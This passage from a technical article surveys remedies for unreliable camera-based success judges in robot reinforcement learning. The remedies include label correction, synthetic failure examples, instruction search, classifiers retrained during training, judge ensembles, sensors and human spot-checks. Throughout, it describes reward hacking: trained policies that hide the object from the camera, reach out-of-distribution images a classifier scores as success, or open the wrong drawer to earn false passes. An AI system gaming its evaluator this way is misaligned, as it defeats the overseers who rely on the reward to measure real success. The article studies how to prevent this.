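The Rogan–Gladen correction can be applied to one label at a time. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a pass becomes 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 and a fail becomes −0.05/0.85 = −0.059. The corrected labels for real successes then average 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1.

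If every attempt has the same error rates and gets one label at the end, the correction achieves very little. The corrected reward is the original reward minus FPR, divided by *J*, so it ranks policies the same way. GRPO would cancel the correction completely, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

The correction matters when error rates differ between situations. Suppose a robot can finish a task with its gripper either beside the object or in front of it. The judge's TPR is 90% in both cases, but its FPR is 5% when the object is visible and 50% when the gripper hides it.

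| | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 50% |
| Average uncorrected label | 0.645 | 0.70 |
| Corrected value of a pass | 1.118 | 1.25 |
| Corrected value of a fail | −0.059 | −1.25 |
| Average corrected reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A robot trained on the uncorrected labels would learn to hide the object. Correcting the labels would prevent this, while a reliability weight, like the one EgoForesight puts on human video, would only make the labels from hidden objects count for less. The same reasoning applies to a policy that learns several tasks at once, or to a dataset that mixes human and automatic labels.

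The correction requires measuring both error rates in each situation, with an audit of the size described earlier. Wang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the rates without true labels. Their program collects several rewards for the same action in the same state, treats the most common one as correct and counts how often the others differ. This suits random sensor errors, but a frozen judge normally gives the same label each time it processes the same video, so its systematic errors would count as correct.

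Corrected rewards are right on average, but they also vary more. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples that one learning algorithm needs, and for pass-or-fail rewards the bound is proportional to 1/*J*². Compared with error-free labels, the bound is 1.4 times as high for a *J* of 0.85, 3.3 times for FailBench's best judge and about 18 times for VLAW's judge before Guo and colleagues raised the threshold. The correction breaks down when *J* is near 0.

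Wang and colleagues tested the method on games and simple control tasks with artificial errors, not on a robot arm. When the method used estimated error rates, the average score over five Atari games was 84.6% higher than with uncorrected rewards at an error rate of 10%, and 80.8% higher at 30%. Results varied by game, and at 30% correction lowered the Seaquest score from 409 to 262. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole, one algorithm scored 17 out of 200 with heavy noise and 186 after correction. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step, so if errors turn most of those rewards into −1, the best strategy is to let the pole fall immediately. Gains like this wouldn't carry over to a robot that gets one label per attempt.

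*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards by dividing the reward scale into intervals, and it covers errors large enough to change which policy is best. But it still assumes that the error depends only on the true reward. Opening the wrong drawer and opening no drawer both have a true reward of zero, so under this assumption they would have the same chance of a false pass.

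### Giving the judge better examples of failure

Correcting the reward doesn't change the judge. Retraining the judge on more failures can make it more accurate, but robot datasets contain few failures. Lee and colleagues created failed examples from successful recordings. A VLM described each video in detail, and a language model then proposed instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could become a failed attempt to clean the pot. The team also cut videos off at fixed points, and a VLM discarded examples whose grade didn't fit the video and instruction.

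RoboReward trained its smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, on three versions of the data. The table gives the model's mean absolute error on the 1-to-5 scale for each version.

| Training data | All of RoboRewardBench | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs these artificial failures. The overall figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena came from the same two procedures. On RoboArena, which has real policy attempts, the artificial failures made no difference. But the RoboArena part of the training data already included natural failures from the same kind of robot, so the comparison doesn't show whether artificial failures would help on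 a robot with no natural ones. The team didn't train any policies with the weaker versions.

A team with one task can record the failures it worries about. For *PAKT* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with guiding the arm by hand, a person steered the robot and held down a button whenever the task was complete. This gave about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images per task. Many of the failures were deliberate near-misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot, which the paper credits with reducing false positives. *PAKT* then freezes the classifier trained on these images, so it may still label near-misses that nobody staged as successes.

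### Rewriting the judge's instruction

It is also possible to improve a judge without training it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, present Demo2Reward, which searches for a better instruction using 3 to 10 demonstrations. A person marks the frames in which the task is complete. The software then cuts each demonstration off after every frame, which yields many unfinished clips and some finished ones. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The software keeps the new version if it scores higher on

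$$(1-\text{FPR})+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

and repeats this 100 times. One percentage point of FPR counts as much as 100 points of TPR, so the search accepts almost any number of missed successes to avoid a false pass. An instruction that made the judge fail everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely recovers. The team therefore runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

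The table shows the judge's error rates on the clips for four simulated tasks.

| Task | TPR before | TPR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |

The search chose the instructions using these same clips, so the zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they would be on new clips. All the clips also come from successful demonstrations, so the failures among them are only unfinished attempts. The search can teach a judge not to pass an attempt too early, but it has no examples of attempts with the wrong object.

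On the first two tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues report that policies trained with the new instructions succeeded more often than with the original instruction, although *J* had fallen from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the square nut. At a success rate of 10%, *J*/σ rises from 1.6 to 2.7 for the can, which fits the earlier formula. For the square nut it falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so the formula would predict lower success. The judge's error rates on the policy's finished attempts may have been quite different from those on the clips.

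The team used ten demonstrations for a task in which a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a reward based on the gripper's measured position. These results are averages over three runs of a fairly simple task, in which the robot starts out holding the lid.

Some of the new instructions describe the scene wrongly. One calls a blue stick red. Another, for closing a box with its cover, counts an attempt as successful if the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top, without mentioning closing. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such wording matches how the model represents the image. Policies trained with several different instructions reached similar success rates. But an instruction that works by coincidence could stop working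 when the scene changes, and the team warns that the search could overfit if lighting or other visual conditions differ from those in the demonstrations.

### Updating the judge on the policy's own attempts

All these improvements happen before training, but policies exploit errors in the labels during training. In 2019, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers once and then used them as the reward on a real robot arm. The policies found images that were unlike any in the classifiers' training data but that the classifiers scored as successes. These policies failed every test on all three tasks.

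Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps training the classifier and uses the states that the policy visits as examples of failure. To see why this stops exploitation, consider a simple classifier that trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. Let *d*<sub>+</sub>(*s*) be how common the state *s* is among the examples and *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) how common it is among the policy's states. The best possible classifier then outputs

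$$D(s)=\frac{d_+(s)}{d_+(s)+d_\pi(s)}$$

A state that the classifier wrongly scores highly becomes common in the policy's data but never appears among the examples, so its score falls towards zero and the policy has to seek other states. VICE uses a refined version of this formula.

One risk is that the policy's real successes are also labeled as failures. If a successful state is equally common among the success examples and the labeled failures, its score is 0.5, still well above a failure's score. The harm is greater for a success that looks unlike every example. If the examples show a book in the left and middle slots of a shelf, and the robot puts it in the right-hand slot, the classifier learns that this is a failure.

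Asking a person whether the robot succeeded can repair some of this damage, because each success the person confirms is added to the examples. Singh and colleagues asked 25 questions for pushing a mug, 50 for draping a cloth and 75 for shelving a book. They tested each method ten times per task.

| | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
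| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Only the combination worked on all three tasks. The questions covered a tiny share of the images, so they could correct individual mistakes but not replace the thousands of examples from the policy.

#### Recent systems

EvoHIL, which counts every image without a person's confirmation as a provisional failure, uses much the same idea. Zhang and colleagues analyse the resulting bias. If a person confirms a real success in situation *o* with probability *q*(*o*), then

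$$P(\text{confirmed}\mid o)=q(o)\,P(\text{success}\mid o)$$

As long as *q* is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores are too low but in the right order. Suppose instead that the operator confirms 90% of the successes in plain view and 40% of those behind the gripper. A hidden state with an 80% chance of being a success would then score 0.32, below the 0.45 of a visible state with a 50% chance. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because a false pass ends the attempt and distorts later estimates of how good each action is. As a safeguard, they replace the old classifier gradually, and only if the retrained one has high enough balanced accuracy on separate images.

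The complete EvoHIL system had the highest success rates on six real tasks under changed lighting. It also generates movements differently and trains on artificially relit images, so these results can't be attributed to the updated classifier alone.

Wu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their reward model estimates at every step the probability that the attempt will succeed. It learns from the policy's attempts, good and bad. The target for the last step is the true outcome, and the target for each earlier step is the model's own estimate one step later, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to earlier steps. In the full system, called RL with Evolving Rewards, the team keeps updating the reward model on new attempts. On real robots, success rose by 20% to 26% over the initial policy. In conditions unlike the training data, it rose by 35% to 36%, and it was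 15% to 20% higher than when the same reward model was frozen.

This is good evidence for updating a reward model, but the method requires the true outcome of every attempt. If a faulty judge supplied the outcomes, each false pass would also raise the estimates for the steps that led to it.

A reward repaired in this way may also work only for the policy that exposed its faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this outside robotics by training new policies on rewards repaired during earlier training. The new policies did almost as well as possible in three simulated tasks. In the blood sugar monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than the repair had. A robotics team that repairs a judge over 5,000 attempts should therefore be careful about using it unchanged for 50,000.

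### Adding other evidence to the reward

Updating a judge doesn't help if the camera can't show the difference between success and failure. A sensor on the middle drawer could show that difference directly. In the simulated drawer task, wrong-object failures hardly increased when the policy was rewarded for the measured opening of the named drawer, or when it was trained with the re-rendered reward. Both rewards rely on the simulator's record of where objects are.

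A measurement can be exploited too if it captures only part of the task. Singh and colleagues trained a policy to drape the cloth with a reward based on the distance between the gripper and its goal position. The gripper moved to the right place, but the cloth didn't end up over the box. The same reward was good enough for the lid and pot because the lid was rigid and the gripper was holding it. Force and touch readings probably have similar limits, since they could show that a bolt is tight but not that it is the right bolt. It therefore makes sense to require both a pass from the camera-based judge and a plausible sensor reading.

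#### Several judges

An ensemble is a group of judges that score the same attempt. A cautious reward uses the lowest score, or the average minus some multiple of the spread, so disagreement among the judges lowers the reward. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the strictest version passes an attempt only if every judge passes it.

If a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts and a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a third of the attempts the judge passes are failures. Requiring two such judges to pass an attempt would reduce this share to 3% if their errors were independent, but only to 14% if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between language models from different families. If both judges always passed the upper-drawer failures and no others, the share would be about 35%, slightly worse than with one judge, because the second judge would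 remove some successes and no failures. The judges would also agree on these failures, so the spread would not reveal the errors.

Luo and colleagues used a similar reward, multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a separate success classifier. The resulting gain in success was about 1.5 times the gain from Robometer alone.

#### A share of human labels

People can also check some of the judge's verdicts during training, and it makes most sense to check the passes. In the drawer example, the judge passes 135 of 1,000 attempts. Reviewing those would remove all 45 false passes and take about an eighth as much work as labelling every attempt. The saving shrinks as the robot improves, because the judge passes more attempts. At a success rate of 90%, the same judge would pass about 815 of 1,000.

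In reinforcement learning, it may be enough to check a random share *s* of the passes. If a false pass that a person catches earns a penalty of *k* instead of a reward of 1, opening the upper drawer earns on average

$$(1-s)-ks=1-s(1+k)$$

Opening the middle drawer earns 0.9. With no penalty, checking just over 10% of passes makes it the better choice. With a penalty of 4, checking just over 2% is enough.

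That fixes the policy with the highest expected reward, but wrong-object failures could still become more common early in training, when most attempts get no reward. Under Luo and colleagues' rule, an outcome becomes more common if its reward exceeds the average for all attempts, about 0.1 here. With a penalty of 4, people would have to check about 18% of passes to keep upper-drawer openings from becoming more common. The calculation assumes that the checkers are always right and that the penalty doesn't make learning unstable.

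### Matching the remedy to the error

The remedies differ mainly in what they do about mistakes that a policy can repeat on purpose.

| Remedy | Random errors | Systematic errors | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Fewer false passes, more missed successes | Helps if the failures score below real successes | Fails if the exploited behaviour scores high |
| Corrected reward | Right on average, but noisier | Helps if the team knows the rates in each situation | Fails when training changes the rates |
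| Better failure examples | Can reduce them | Helps with the mistakes the examples cover | Helps only with failures the team foresaw |
| Rewritten instruction | Can reduce them | Helps with passing attempts too early | Little protection against new failures |
| Judge updated during training | Little effect | Helps with mistakes that people or true outcomes expose | Helps while the updates continue |
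| Several judges | Fewer false passes, more missed successes | Helps with errors the judges don't share | Fails on shared errors |
| Sensor or simulator state | Helps with whatever it measures | Helps if it doesn't share the judge's fault | Helps unless it measures only part of the task |
| Human checks of passes | Removes the false passes checked | Removes the false passes checked | Helps if people check enough of them |
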